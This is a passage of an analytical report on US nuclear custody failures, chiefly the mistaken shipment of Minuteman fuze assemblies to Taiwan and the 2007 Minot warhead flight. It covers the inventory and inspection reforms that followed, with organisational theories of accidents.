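Taiwan filed a paper discrepancy report on 19 January 2007, ten to twelve weeks after the parts arrived. Taiwanese officials later said they had told the United States immediately, according to Arms Control Today. They may have raised the matter informally before January, or nobody in Tainan may have opened the containers until then.

The Defense Logistics Agency received the report that month. The US Army command that handled the sale took no further action until 5 June, four and a half months later, when it entered a follow-up in the online system. Donald notes that the rules required a follow-up sooner. The agency did not fully process the complaint until after the parts were found in March 2008.

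Sources differ on what Taiwan said. Randolph writes in *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, the Air Force's announcement of the case, that Taiwan reported receiving four nose cones instead of batteries. Arms Control Today writes that Taiwan reported only that the batteries had not come, and that Pentagon officials assumed they had sent the wrong type of battery. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Ryan Henry, a senior Pentagon policy official, blamed the early communications and said "we thought we were hearing one thing". The censors left no description of the report's contents.

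Both versions can be true if Randolph was describing the final messages of March 2008 and Arms Control Today the earlier ones. The stock number probably caused much of the confusion here too. Anyone who looked up the order would have seen four batteries listed, and a supply clerk in Taiwan could hardly be expected to know the official name of a classified American missile part.

At some point the Defense Logistics Agency authorised disposal of the goods without first finding out what they were. Disposal would have been a sensible way to avoid the cost of returning a wrong battery, but it could have sent a missile fuze to a scrapyard or a buyer, and the complaint would have been closed. Donald judged that the agency's handling could have allowed the parts to be compromised.

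Taiwan prevented this by keeping the parts and, according to Spencer and colleagues, repeatedly asking about them. The recipients also caught the error in the Minot and Barksdale case. But the Barksdale crew could recognise a warhead and alert their own commanders the same evening, while Taiwan had to work through a complaints system based on stock numbers.

On 20 March 2008, after further exchanges, Pentagon officials realised that Taiwan had the fuze assemblies. The next day the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States there in place of an embassy, secured all four. They were back at Hill on 25 March, the day the Pentagon announced the mistake. Randolph reports that Lieutenant General Carter Ham of the Joint Staff said at the press conference that the United States had regained custody within a few hours of Taiwan's notice. That is true only of Taiwan's last notice,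 which came fourteen months after its first written one.

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects to American arms sales there. Its foreign ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", and President Bush discussed the matter by telephone with President Hu Jintao on 26 March. Henry said the shipment was purely an error and did not reflect a change in policy.

### Why no count showed a loss

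The four fuze assemblies were in the wrong place for three years, about half of that time on a shelf in Utah. Stock counts did not reveal this because the containers matched the records.

| Date | Where the four parts were | How the supply system identified them |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2005 | F.E. Warren, segregated storage | Forward sections |
| March 2005 to July 2006 | Hill, unclassified warehouse | Unidentified, later helicopter batteries |
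| From 1 August 2006 | On the way to Taiwan | Helicopter batteries |
| From 25 October and 9 November 2006 | Tainan | Helicopter batteries, delivered |
| From 19 January 2007 | Tainan | A disputed delivery of batteries |
| 21 March 2008 | American Institute in Taiwan | Forward sections |

The quarterly checks at Hill probably did not include the parts, because the parts had arrived as excess stock, which EG&G could leave out. Including them might have made little difference, since a count by stock number would have found four boxes marked as batteries and, presumably, four batteries in the records.

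A count that followed the rules might have caught the mistake. Counters were supposed to open any box without a factory seal and count the contents, and containers packed at an Air Force base probably did not have a battery maker's seal. In November 2006, the month the fourth part reached Tainan, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that staff at Defense Logistics Agency depots did not always open boxes without factory seals.

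The Air Force could also have noticed the loss. F.E. Warren had four fewer forward sections, and the stock at Hill should have risen by four. To notice that it hadn't, someone needed a record of goods in transit. In 2008 an Air Force and Defense Logistics Agency team sent imaginary forward sections through the system to map each step. They found that a central computer rejected the Air Force's issue records because of faulty formatting, and that staff had to correct and resubmit each one by hand before the part showed up as in transit. Thousands of transactions needed correcting this way. The two organisations' systems also did not always generate the automatic query that should follow when goods don't arrive.

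Unless someone corrected the records, the four parts would have left F.E. Warren's books without appearing on anyone else's. Donald's released text does not settle whether this happened. The depot's stock of batteries had also risen by four without a purchase. An unexplained gain is as good a sign of a mix-up as an unexplained loss, but people are much less likely to investigate extra batteries than missing ones.

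Donald found that the Air Force could not say exactly how many Mk-12 forward sections it should have, because its records of how many it had made, used up, thrown away and kept were incomplete. So even a count of every forward section would not have shown that four were missing.

Air Force auditors found related record-keeping failures while the parts were in Taiwan, but they did not discover the mistaken shipment. In May 2007 they reported that 20 of the 21 line items they had sampled at Hill were not properly accounted for, according to Arms Control Today. Even from a small sample, that is strong evidence of a problem. According to *Inspectors Had Concerns* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the auditors warned that poor records of missile parts could lead to "inadvertent technology transfers". By then the four parts had been abroad for more than half a year, and Taiwan had complained four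 months earlier.

### Looking for signs of tampering

Donald's team also had to consider whether anyone had studied or altered the parts. Eight of its thirty-six members came from naval intelligence and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. Investigators interviewed staff of the American Institute in Taiwan and examined the four returned forward sections and their packaging in detail. They compared these with three forward sections that had never left American custody, to help tell marks left by handling in Taiwan from ordinary wear.

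The censors removed the results, along with the summary of a separate criminal investigative report dated 9 May 2008. They left in a glossary from the team's first assessment, written in April, which includes abbreviations for the People's Republic of China, the National Security Agency and two intelligence centres that study foreign missiles and air forces. The blacked-out pages therefore probably dealt with whether China could have learned anything, but the glossary doesn't show what the team concluded.

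The public evidence suggests an honest error rather than diversion, meaning a deliberate transfer to someone who should not have the item. Donald attributes the shipment to a series of supply mistakes, and Taiwan would have been unlikely to complain if it had been part of a plot. There is little public evidence on whether anyone examined the parts during their seventeen months in Taiwan. The Pentagon said only that it understood Taiwan had put them in storage on arrival.

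### One error in 180,000

EG&G advertised a rate of one classified shipping error for every 180,000 issues from the warehouse. Donald called the figure suspect because it counted only errors for which recipients had filed valid discrepancy reports with the depot. A 2005 audit had found that Air Force bases failed to file 61 percent of the required reports.

If bases filed only 39 percent of the required reports, and the same was true of every recipient and every kind of error, the real rate would have been about one in 70,000 (180,000 × 0.39 = 70,200). This correction may be too large, because people may be more careful to report a mistake with a secret part than with a box of bolts. But it may well be too small, because a recipient who shelves a box unopened, as the depot did with the containers from F.E. Warren, never learns that there is anything to report.

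The number of errors behind the figure is not public either. If EG&G had based it on a single reported error in 180,000 issues, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of reported errors would run from one in 32,000 to one in 7 million.

It is also unclear whether the figure of 180,000 covers all issues or only classified ones. Hill's depot supplied two fighter wings, the repair shops on the base and units around the world, and it assembled field hospitals for the Army, so classified parts were probably a small share of its work. If the figure covers all issues, the chance of an error with any one classified part was much higher than the figure suggests.

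| Share of the 180,000 issues that were classified | Errors per classified issue, if recipients reported every error | Errors per classified issue, if they reported 39 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 700 |

The shares in the table are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the choice of denominator can matter far more than the missing reports.

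The count probably did not include the Taiwan shipment. The Defense Logistics Agency had not resolved Taiwan's complaint, and until March 2008 everyone on the American side thought it concerned an unclassified battery. The depot's records also showed that it had filled the order correctly, sending four items with the right stock number to the right customer. The depot made its mistake when it received the containers, and EG&G's figure measured only outgoing shipments.

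## What changed after 2008, and the shipping errors that followed

### Counting everything by serial number

Ordinary stock counts had never shown that four fuze assemblies were missing, so in late March 2008 Defense Secretary Gates ordered the Air Force, the Navy and the Defense Logistics Agency to each carry out a "physical inventory by serial number" of all the nuclear weapons and related material they held. Donald's team, which was investigating the Taiwan shipment at the same time, worked separately and exchanged no findings with the people doing the inventory.

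On 2 May, at the suggestion of Donald's team, Gates also gave the Air Force until 25 May to reconstruct its inventory of Minuteman III forward sections, including how many it had ever acquired and how many it had used up. The difference would show how many it should still have.

Suppose the records showed 1,000 forward sections acquired, 300 used up in tests and 200 scrapped. The Air Force should then have 500. If counters found 480, the other 20 might be lost, or somebody might have scrapped them decades earlier without filing the paperwork, and a recount would not show which.

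The Air Force was in a similar position in May 2008 because of the gaps Donald found in its records. Its own inventory report is dated 25 May, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations to Improve the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2009).

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a total for the items it could not reconcile. Press reports in June 2008, citing unnamed officials, said the military could not locate hundreds of nuclear missile components. If so, the number probably included parts destroyed or used up without anyone recording it, and it would have left out parts that never had a record.

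A serial-number inventory also depends on where people look. The order covered material in each organisation's possession or custody, and counters naturally start where the records place it. They will not find a forward section in a box marked as a battery unless they open the battery boxes.

One such box turned up after March 2008. It held the fifth forward section, which the depot at Hill had stored under a different battery's stock number. This section had reached unclassified storage by a similar route to the other four, so Donald concluded that the first mistake was not isolated. The released text omits who found the fifth section and how.

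### "Empty" containers and mismatched tags

Donald's team found more unrecorded parts at Hill in the isothermal room, a store with controlled temperature and humidity for parts that the Air Force had set aside for aging tests. The Air Force had moved the store from San Antonio in 1998 and at first required someone to staff it. In 1999 the missile repair group took it over, locked it and left it to a scheduler.

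Over the following years, parts unrelated to the tests piled up in the room. Many were in unknown condition and did not appear in any inventory, and staff had stopped doing the required quarterly counts. The test samples and the floor were dirty, and someone had been eating there. Donald printed a photograph of containers all tagged "EMPTY" and another of one such container with a part inside.

An "EMPTY" tag can hide a part even better than a wrong stock number, because nobody needs to count the contents of a container marked empty. The four boxes in the Taiwan case were at least counted as four batteries, so someone taking inventory had a reason to visit the shelf and perhaps open one.

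Serial numbers were sometimes wrong too. At Minot, a newly unpacked dispenser for chaff, the metal strips that confuse enemy radar, had different serial numbers on its outside and inside tags. Tape on an adapter for hoisting forward sections also gave the wrong serial number. On some inventory forms, staff had swapped the serial numbers and part numbers. Other forms had incomplete or scribbled-out numbers, and Donald's team could not always reconstruct the full number from the paperwork.

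Miscopied serial numbers are less dangerous than wrong stock numbers because they usually match nothing on the list, so someone has to explain the discrepancy.

The Air Force had already received a warning about the records at Hill. In the May 2007 audit, which found that 20 of 21 sampled items were not properly accounted for, auditors looked at parts of both the Minuteman and the older Peacekeeper missile. They also found that staff did not count the parts well enough to match them with the computer records, according to a newspaper story cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the auditors picked the 21 items at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of bad records runs from about 76 percent to nearly 100 percent, so the problem was almost certainly widespread.

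Hill's record-keeping problems were older than that. In September 2003 the Pentagon's inspector general found about $9.5 million worth of material there that was missing from the repair shops' records, and about $10.9 million of excess material on shop floors and in storage areas. In March 2008, the month the Taiwan error came to light, Air Force auditors again found inaccurate records for stored parts.

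The repair group's own quality inspectors recorded no problems with the control of material in 2007, perhaps partly because they inspected infrequently. In one of the group's squadrons, they carried out only 36 percent of the scheduled core inspections in the year to February 2008. After Donald's team raised its concerns, the Air Force sent its own reviewers to Hill in April. The reviewers confirmed the team's findings and described the quality inspectors as complacent.

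### New rules for bombers, and a category for parts

On 5 June 2008, two weeks after Donald signed his report, Gates announced the resignations of Air Force Secretary Wynne and the service's chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. Donald had traced both the Minot flight and the Taiwan shipment to a gradual erosion of nuclear standards and weak oversight by Air Force leaders.

By then the Air Force had rewritten its rules for handling bomber weapons. A revised instruction of 17 January 2008 again required the signed transfers that the bomber bases had dropped. The Department of Defense Inspector General tracked this and later changes up to the summer of 2009.

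| Gap in August 2007 | New rule | Position in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signed for bomber weapons as they changed hands | The two custodians meet, check serial numbers on the weapons and sign a custody form | In force since January 2008 |
| Nuclear and inert missiles shared shelters | Units store them apart; exceptions need approval from headquarters | In force since January 2008 |
| Schedule changes did not reach everyone | Wing commanders approve the schedule and every change to it | In force |
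| The controller released a pylon without checking it | The senior controller checks that the load matches the mission before any move | In force; quarterly evaluations of controllers still in draft |
| A navigator looked at one missile | Crews have inspection rules for ferry flights, and two weapons-qualified people accept the load | In force since May 2008 |
| Nobody could see where weapons were at a given moment | The Air Force develops real-time tracking | Not finished |

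The signed transfer rule might not have stopped the Minot pylon. Crews must fill in the form when a warhead or weapon leaves a storage structure or passes between people in separate organisations, but a crew that believes a pylon is inert has no reason to fill it in. Separate storage and the controller's check do more to prevent this kind of error, because both apply before anyone has to decide whether a load is nuclear.

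After the flight, investigators had also recommended treating every storage shelter as if it held nuclear weapons, which would have eliminated the problem. The Air Force refused. It argued that inert missiles do not present the same risk, that units lacked the people to do this, and that guards who thought they were protecting a warhead might use too much force. Security staff at Minot and at Whiteman Air Force Base, home of the B-2 bombers, agreed that they were understaffed.

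The refusal is defensible as long as the two kinds of missile are stored in separate buildings. But the rule allowed mixed storage as a last resort, with cones, ropes and placards around the inert missiles. The bomber bases had used roughly the same markings before they reduced them to a sheet of paper. The Department of Defense Inspector General counted the recommendation as closed.

The Air Force reversed the 1999 decision to treat missile forward sections as ordinary spares. It created a new supply category, nuclear weapons-related materiel, with its own handling rules and tracking by serial number. This restored much of what the San Antonio centre had done until the 1990s.

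The Air Force also reorganised its command structure to reduce the overlap in nuclear responsibilities. Donald had complained that the new headquarters staff directorate had no power to enforce standards. In November 2008 the Air Force replaced it with one that reported directly to the chief of staff. On 7 August 2009 it activated Air Force Global Strike Command to run both the nuclear bombers and the land-based missiles, which had belonged to two different commands. It is hard to test whether this improved custody, because the new command came at the same time as the other changes.

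### Broken fax machines

Problems with the new custody rule appeared within months. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, one of the three Minuteman bases, had to fax a signed copy of the custody form to the officer who kept the weapons accounts each time a weapon changed hands. When Donald's team visited in the spring of 2008, crews in the field were sending e-mails with typed names instead, because, the accounts officer said, most of the fax machines in the field were broken.

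The crews may still have been checking the serial numbers, in which case the physical part of the rule worked, but a typed name is poor evidence that the named person was there. The accounts officer also lacked the twelve months of experience managing nuclear maintenance that the new rule required, and the base had not asked for a waiver. Minot's equivalent officer lacked it too, but Minot had obtained a waiver.

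The Air Force had been slow to share the lessons of the Minot flight. The two missile organisations at Hill had received no report on it until Donald's team asked how they had responded. They had done nothing, but after reading the report, both decided it contained steps worth taking. The headquarters above the three missile bases had held training days and sent messages about the basic facts, but it had not asked the bases to look for similar weaknesses.

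A steering group of Air Force generals was meanwhile working through a list of about 130 actions arising from the Minot inquiries. Donald saw no way for the group to measure the overall health of the nuclear force. He recommended that the Air Force re-examine the whole list and find ways to test whether the actions had any lasting effect.

### Inspectors who saw nothing wrong

Inspections covered every step that failed at Minot, from opening the shelter to the aircrew's acceptance of the load, so they should have caught the loosened custody rules long before 2007. The Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) found no inspection report in which inspectors questioned the bomber units' practice of assuming that custody had not changed unless a weapon was due to leave the base.

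Inspections were not much better after the flight. Between September 2007 and April 2008, inspectors carried out 21 inspections of nuclear units and rated 20 satisfactory. The Board called such a pass rate "somewhat incredible" even by the standards of earlier years, when the force had received far more attention. Board members had seen confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after the flight.

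Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the Air Force, took part in these inspections and considered five of the units unsatisfactory. But only the Air Force's own team decided the ratings, and at least four of those five passed.

The Air Force set no formal qualifications for its inspectors and gave them no formal training. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency offered the only course, which first ran in April 2008. The Board also heard widespread complaints that Air Force instructions had become vaguer since the early 1990s, so inspectors and supervisors argued over what the rules required.

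The Board found little to criticise in the Navy's inspections of its missile submarines. Twelve to fifteen inspectors spent three or four days with a submarine crew, and every finding had to cite a specific instruction or manual. An Air Force inspection took 65 to 80 people and six to eight days, but it covered a whole bomber or missile base rather than one crew, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it suggests that clear criteria matter more than a large team.

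The Defense Science Board recommended that the outside agency assess the inspectors instead of inspecting units in parallel with them. This makes sense if the ratings are the problem, because a second inspection that cannot change a rating does little good.

### What closing a recommendation meant

By the summer of 2009 the Air Force had closed 74 of the 107 unclassified recommendations that the Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed. The 74 included two that the Air Force had decided it could not carry out as written. It had closed 11 of 12 recommendations on accountability and 14 of 15 on scheduling, but only two of four on tracking, one of four on security and none of the three on leadership.

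These figures are better evidence that the Air Force wrote new rules than that the rules worked. The review covered only the bomber side and started from the Air Force's own account of its actions. The reviewers verified most of the entries and visited Barksdale, Minot and Whiteman. At the scheduling meetings they attended, every supervisor had the current schedule, which had not been true at Minot in August 2007, but people tend to be better prepared when auditors are present.

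The reviewers also noticed gaps in the new rules. The revised B-52 loading manual required a safety-status check on each missile before loading but gave no guidance on checks once the missiles were on the aircraft. "No-notice" inspections could now come with up to 72 hours' warning, which is enough time to tidy a shelter and brief a crew, but probably not to change how the crew usually works.

Real-time tracking was the least finished part of the programme. In 2009 the headquarters above the bomber wings tracked weapons movements through Minot's own software, e-mails and telephone calls from Whiteman. The Air Force expected a SharePoint site to take over that August and a much larger logistics system to replace it permanently by 2015. It cancelled the larger system in 2012 after spending about $1 billion on it.

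Security managers at Whiteman also said they were 18 people short, and crews there and at Minot were maintaining nuclear weapons with test equipment from the 1960s. The reviewers warned that the improvements would not last without continued funding and staff, because much of the momentum behind them came from public scrutiny and pressure from Congress.

### Too many inspections

When the Defense Science Board reviewed the Air Force again in 2011, it found that the problem was now too much inspection rather than too little. According to Hans Kristensen's article *Defense Science Board*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, the Air Force had increased inspections so much after the Minot flight that units had neither the time nor the resources to correct the faults inspectors found. At some sites in Europe, where American squadrons look after nuclear bombs on allied bases, 80 to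 90 inspectors would arrive to inspect a unit of fewer than 150 people.

Some Air Force leaders wanted to keep this pace until they had restored a "zero-defect culture". The Board thought units could end up working to satisfy inspectors instead of preparing for their mission. It recommended a gradual return to inspections every 18 months, with extra ones only after a failed rating or a clear decline. This finding is consistent with the one from 2008, since inspections are of little use if they pass nearly everyone or leave no time for repairs.

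The Board judged that the bomber and missile units were again giving special attention to nuclear work, but that the organisations supporting them were not fully doing so. Engineering requests concerning re-entry vehicles rose from 100 in 2007 to 1,100 in 2010. The increase could mean that people had started to report problems they used to ignore, or that the equipment was getting worse.

Serious security problems that inspectors found at European bases in 2008 were apparently still there in 2010. Kristensen also points out that the Board did not describe in detail how the units' proficiency had changed, which would be the most useful thing to know after three years of extra inspections.

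Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two more reviews in 2014, after missile officers at Malmstrom cheated on proficiency tests. Welch, who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry into the Minot flight, led one with a retired admiral, John Harvey, and Pentagon staff carried out the other. The results, which Hagel presented that November, included complaints about old equipment, neglect by senior leaders and, again, excessive inspections.

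The best-known example was a single set of tools for attaching warheads to Minuteman missiles, which the three missile bases shared and sent to one another by Federal Express. The crews kept track of the tools well enough to keep using them, so this was hardly a custody failure. But it suggests that six years of reform had added rules and inspectors without providing enough spare equipment.

No second flight like the one from Minot has become public. That is mildly encouraging, but the Taiwan error went undiscovered for three years and was found only because the customer kept complaining.

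### Los Alamos, 2017, and Y-12, 2019

Confirmed shipping errors since then have come from other parts of the government. In June 2017 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico had sent small amounts of special nuclear material (a category that covers plutonium and enriched uranium) by commercial air cargo. The material went to government sites in California and South Carolina. Staff had packed it for road transport, and federal rules did not allow it to go by air in that form.

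The agency did not publish the exact quantities. The material reached the right recipients, so this broke transport rules but was not a loss of custody. The danger was that an air accident can be more severe than a road transport container is built to survive.

The error at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes uranium parts for warheads, is closer to the Taiwan case. In July 2019 the Energy Department disclosed that the plant might have mischaracterised waste that it sent to the Nevada National Security Site for burial from 2013 to 2018. The paperwork described the waste as low-level radioactive, but some of it may have contained other hazardous material that required different treatment.

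As at Hill, the recipients relied on the sender's description of what was in the containers. The Y-12 error lasted longer than the one at Hill and is harder to correct, because the recipient buries what it receives. Taiwan could compare the contents of the box with its order, but a burial site has no use for the contents and little reason to look at them again. The public learned of the Y-12 error from the department's announcement and the protests by Nevada's politicians that followed.

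The Pentagon inspector general's 2026 follow-up on emergency arms shipments to Taiwan covered conventional weapons, so it cannot show how well the Air Force now tracks missile parts. But eighteen years after Gates ordered his count, equipment without serial numbers could still be shipped to Taiwan without proper labels.

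## What the failures have in common, and how reliable custody can be

Many of the same errors occurred with the warheads that left Minot and the fuze assemblies that reached Taiwan, even though the items passed through different commands and were handled mostly by different kinds of workers, airmen with flashlights in the first case and warehouse clerks with barcode scanners in the second.

### Nine kinds of error

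| Kind of error | Minot to Barksdale, 2007 | Fuzes to Taiwan, 2005 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| A changed plan misses the working documents | Yes. The swap of pylons never reached the slides | No sign of it |
| Look-alike items share a store | Yes. Live and inert missiles stood in one shelter | Partly. Missile parts and other goods sat in closed containers in one warehouse |
| People trust a label over the contents | Yes. The team followed a pylon number on a whiteboard | Yes. Depot staff went by the markings and never opened the containers |
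| People skip checks because they believe the load is harmless | Yes. The handling team, a driver and the navigator | Yes, once the containers carried a battery's stock number |
| An address is out of date | No | Probably. The delivery code dated from before 1995 |
| Nobody acts on an alarm | Yes. The maintenance bay chief's telephone call | Yes. The missing receipt and Taiwan's complaint |
| An inventory cannot detect a swap | No. The tracking software was right, but nobody looked | Yes. Counts by stock number matched the records |
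| Special controls merge into general ones | Partly. Bombers joined a mainly conventional command, and signed transfers lapsed | Yes. Missile parts became ordinary spares in 1999 |
| Nobody is in overall charge | Yes, above the bomb wing | Yes. Four organisations disagreed about who looked after the missile |

The changed plan at Minot and the outdated address at Hill involve much the same fault, a record that nobody updated after a change. The slides at Minot stayed wrong for about two weeks after somebody swapped the pylons. The old delivery code at Hill stayed in the system for ten years after the depot replaced it. People could make these errors even if they read the documents correctly, because the documents were already wrong.

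The difference in inventories explains why the warhead error, though more dangerous, lasted only a day and a half, while the error with the forward sections lasted three years. Minot's records of its warheads were correct throughout. After the flight, the Air Force checked every nuclear weapon in its custody, and its generals told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the count had been successful. It could not do the same for the forward sections, because it did not know how many it should have.

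Some of the overlap in the table is unavoidable, because the categories come from reading the two cases together, and investigators who look for lapses usually find some. The same faults also turned up where nothing went wrong, which is better evidence than the overlap. The Defense Science Board met crews who had no part in the flight and were unsure which checks applied to a missile without a warhead, and Donald found the same labelling errors at all three missile bases. So these faults were common and usually did no visible harm.

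Of the later cases, the waste from Y-12 is another example of people trusting a label instead of checking the contents, while the Los Alamos air shipments fit none of the nine kinds of failure.

### The official diagnosis

The Defense Science Board traced the trouble to the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 the bombers stopped standing alert, armed and ready to take off at short notice. In June 1992 the Air Force abolished Strategic Air Command, which had run both its bombers and its land-based missiles, and divided the forces among three commands. None of the three focused mainly on nuclear weapons. The bombers went to Air Combat Command, which mostly flew fighters.

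The Board measured the loss of attention to the nuclear mission by the rank of the people responsible for it. In 1990 a four-star general led the command whose daily business was nuclear bombers and missiles. By 2007, at the headquarters above the bomber wings, the most senior person with the nuclear mission as a main job was a colonel. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the mission. The B-52 course for new crews at Barksdale included one simulator session on it and no flights, and the instructors were not qualified for the mission.

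Having fewer weapons did not make the work proportionally simpler. The United States had more than 9,000 strategic warheads deployed in the late 1980s and planned to have no more than 2,200 by 2012, a cut of about three-quarters. But the number of types of aircraft, submarines, missiles and warheads on the Board's lists fell by less than a third, from 28 in 1990 to 20 in 2007. Each type needs its own manuals, tools and trained people, no matter how few of that type remain.

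The Air Force's own Blue Ribbon Review, led by Major General Polly Peyer, agreed that attention had shrunk since 1991 and that experience had been lost, but it put more weight on seventeen years of continuous combat operations with a shrinking force. It reached a much milder overall verdict, that the Air Force's nuclear weapons were safe and secure and that the arrangement worked despite being split among several commands.

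Three months later Donald named that split as a root cause. When his team asked who was responsible for keeping the Minuteman missile in working order, the four organisations involved gave conflicting answers, and the official documents also conflicted. In 2006 one of the organisations had cut the main engineering support contract by $25 million a year, a fifth of its value, without reviewing the risk in detail. The steering group of generals that oversaw nuclear matters had 24 members and worked by consensus. Only half of the 22 senior commanders and deputies at the relevant missile units and depots had a background in a missile-related field.

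Former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger led another task force, which reported on the Air Force in 2008 and then on the whole Defense Department. The task force also blamed a loss of focus and expertise, and it recommended putting the bombers and missiles back under one command, which the Air Force did in 2009.

All this fits the Minot flight well, but the Taiwan shipment is harder to explain in the same way. The Defense Science Board reported in February 2008 that the missile force was the part of the Air Force that had kept its focus. Its members had met the commander of the wing at F.E. Warren and some of the wing's operations, maintenance, safety and security staff while four of that base's forward sections were in Tainan. The list of meetings includes nobody from the base's supply side. Peyer also judged the missile force sound in his review. Both reviews came out only a few weeks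 before the Pentagon found the fuzes.

The Board may have been right about the missile crews, since the fault lay mostly with shippers, item managers and the depot. If so, attention from commanders is not enough unless it reaches the people who print the labels.

The Navy offers a rough comparison. Its Strategic Systems Programs office, which looks after submarine missiles, had kept much the same organisation and status since 1957, and reviewers repeatedly praised it. That suggests stability and having one office in charge help. Donald collected information on the Navy's methods but drew no conclusions because he had not studied them in depth.

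### Warnings in 1995, 1998 and 2006

Advisory panels had warned about the decline for years. In 1995 an advisory committee on nuclear weapons found the bomber units proud and highly competent, but warned that their expertise would fade as commanders with nuclear experience rotated out, unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it. In 1998 a Defense Science Board task force reported a widespread belief that nuclear careers no longer offered prospects, and noted that the bombers' command had stopped nuclear readiness inspections for three years. In 2006 another task force described senior leaders' attention to nuclear weapons management since the Cold War as "minimal at best".

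The Air Force had reached similar conclusions. A July 1998 headquarters study, which Donald quotes, identified too few experienced people, poor measurement of the force's health, and sometimes contradictory guidance. Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that officials had responded to each set of problems over the years, but that the fixes had not lasted.

These warnings were right about the direction of change but did not foresee how the failures would happen. None of the passages the Board reprinted mentions custody transfers, storage or stock numbers. In 1998, reviewers still found a high level of expertise in the units with nuclear tasks. Either standards fell later, or they were already slipping in ways that visiting experts did not notice.

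Many of the people behind the diagnosis had spent their careers in nuclear forces, including Welch, who once commanded Strategic Air Command. They knew the subject, but they also had a reason to want more money, rank and attention for it. The Air Force's headquarters nuclear staff paid for the study by Spencer and colleagues, which reached a similar conclusion. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but the four reports came from one small professional community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

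### Who lost their jobs

After the flight, the Air Force suspended 90 people from nuclear duties as a precaution, then reinstated those who had not been involved. Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 25 people had failed in their duties, roughly ten of them in handling and flying the missiles and the rest in scheduling. Thirteen faced action under military law. Seven leaders lost their posts, including one wing commander and two group commanders.

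According to Spencer and colleagues, no general faced discipline over the Minot flight. Discipline over the Taiwan shipment reached higher ranks. The lieutenant general in charge of logistics at Air Force headquarters, the major general who ran the logistics centre at Hill and the colonel who directed the missile programme office were all punished, retired or both. Wynne and Moseley also had to resign. Donald's report identified officers he thought accountable, but censors removed those pages.

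Senator John Warner saw a contradiction in the Air Force's position. Its witnesses attributed the Minot flight to a breakdown among a small group of airmen and also described a decline lasting more than a decade. Both can be true, but they call for different remedies. Discipline affects only the people in the job when an error is discovered. Those who ended the practice of signed transfers for bomber weapons, or who left the old delivery code unchanged in 1995, had probably moved on long before the errors were discovered.

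### Accidents as a normal product

The Defense Science Board treated the decline as a lapse from a standard that the nuclear force had met for decades and could meet again. Several scholars of organisations doubt that such a standard can hold for long.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so failures spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

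His theory only partly fits Minot. The slides, printed schedules, shared drive and whiteboard did combine in an unexpected way, but no part of the move was tightly coupled. The loaded bomber stood on the ground for about fifteen hours, and in that time anyone with a flashlight could have caught the error in a minute.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's argument against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, including some from the years when Strategic Air Command was at its strictest. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots had started to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove out and stopped them.

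This weakens the idea that the Air Force could return to a golden age. But the dangers Sagan found were mostly false alarms, crashes and errors in command. Levin said at the hearing that no breach of nuclear procedures on the scale of Minot had happened before. Strategic Air Command was also more secretive, so similar mistakes may have stayed hidden.

Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* describes three ways adding guards or checks can backfire. The new guards or checks can share a weakness with the existing ones. People can work less carefully because they think someone else will catch the error. And managers can take bigger risks because they feel protected. Minot is a clear example of the second, because people at the shelters took one another's word for the payloads.

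### How practice drifts from the rules

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how NASA engineers saw damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on flights before the one that broke apart in 1986. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to accept it and raised the amount they considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and she stressed that the engineers were following their organisation's rules. Something similar happened at Minot, where the pylon markings dwindled over the years without an accident to suggest that this mattered.

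Donald held a related view. Citing the investigations of both shuttle disasters, he wrote that the chance of a major failure rises in proportion to the number of small uncorrected ones. This is a rule of thumb, and his report offers no data for it, but his examples show how small failures stayed uncorrected. In 2006 inspectors at Malmstrom found a maintenance crew using the wrong tool, not tracking its steps and missing a warning to workers. They gave "oversight" as the cause of all three. The wing bought the right tool and concluded that a reminder about procedures would be enough. At F.E. Warren, inspectors rated it a minor error when a bomb-disposal team entered a silo work cage before finishing its safety checklist, but a major one when someone missed monthly checks of fire extinguishers.

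Scott Snook's idea of practical drift probably fits both custody failures best. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he studied how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The planners had written strict rules for the worst case. Over the following years, each unit made sensible changes to the rules to suit its daily work but assumed that the other units still followed the originals. These differences became apparent only when the units suddenly depended on each other.

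At Minot, the tow driver relied on the breakout crew, and the Barksdale navigator relied on Minot to have prepared the pylons correctly. F.E. Warren relied on the depot to open the containers, and the depot relied on the base to mark them. Each shortcut would have been tolerable if no one else had taken one.

Snook's account also implies that stricter rules after an accident can start the next round of drift if they are too burdensome to follow every day. Attention from senior leaders may slow this drift. Officials and scholars agree on this more than they seem to, but they disagree about whether leaders can keep paying attention for decades while nothing goes wrong. Welch testified that earlier fixes had not endured, which supports the scholars, although he was arguing for another attempt.

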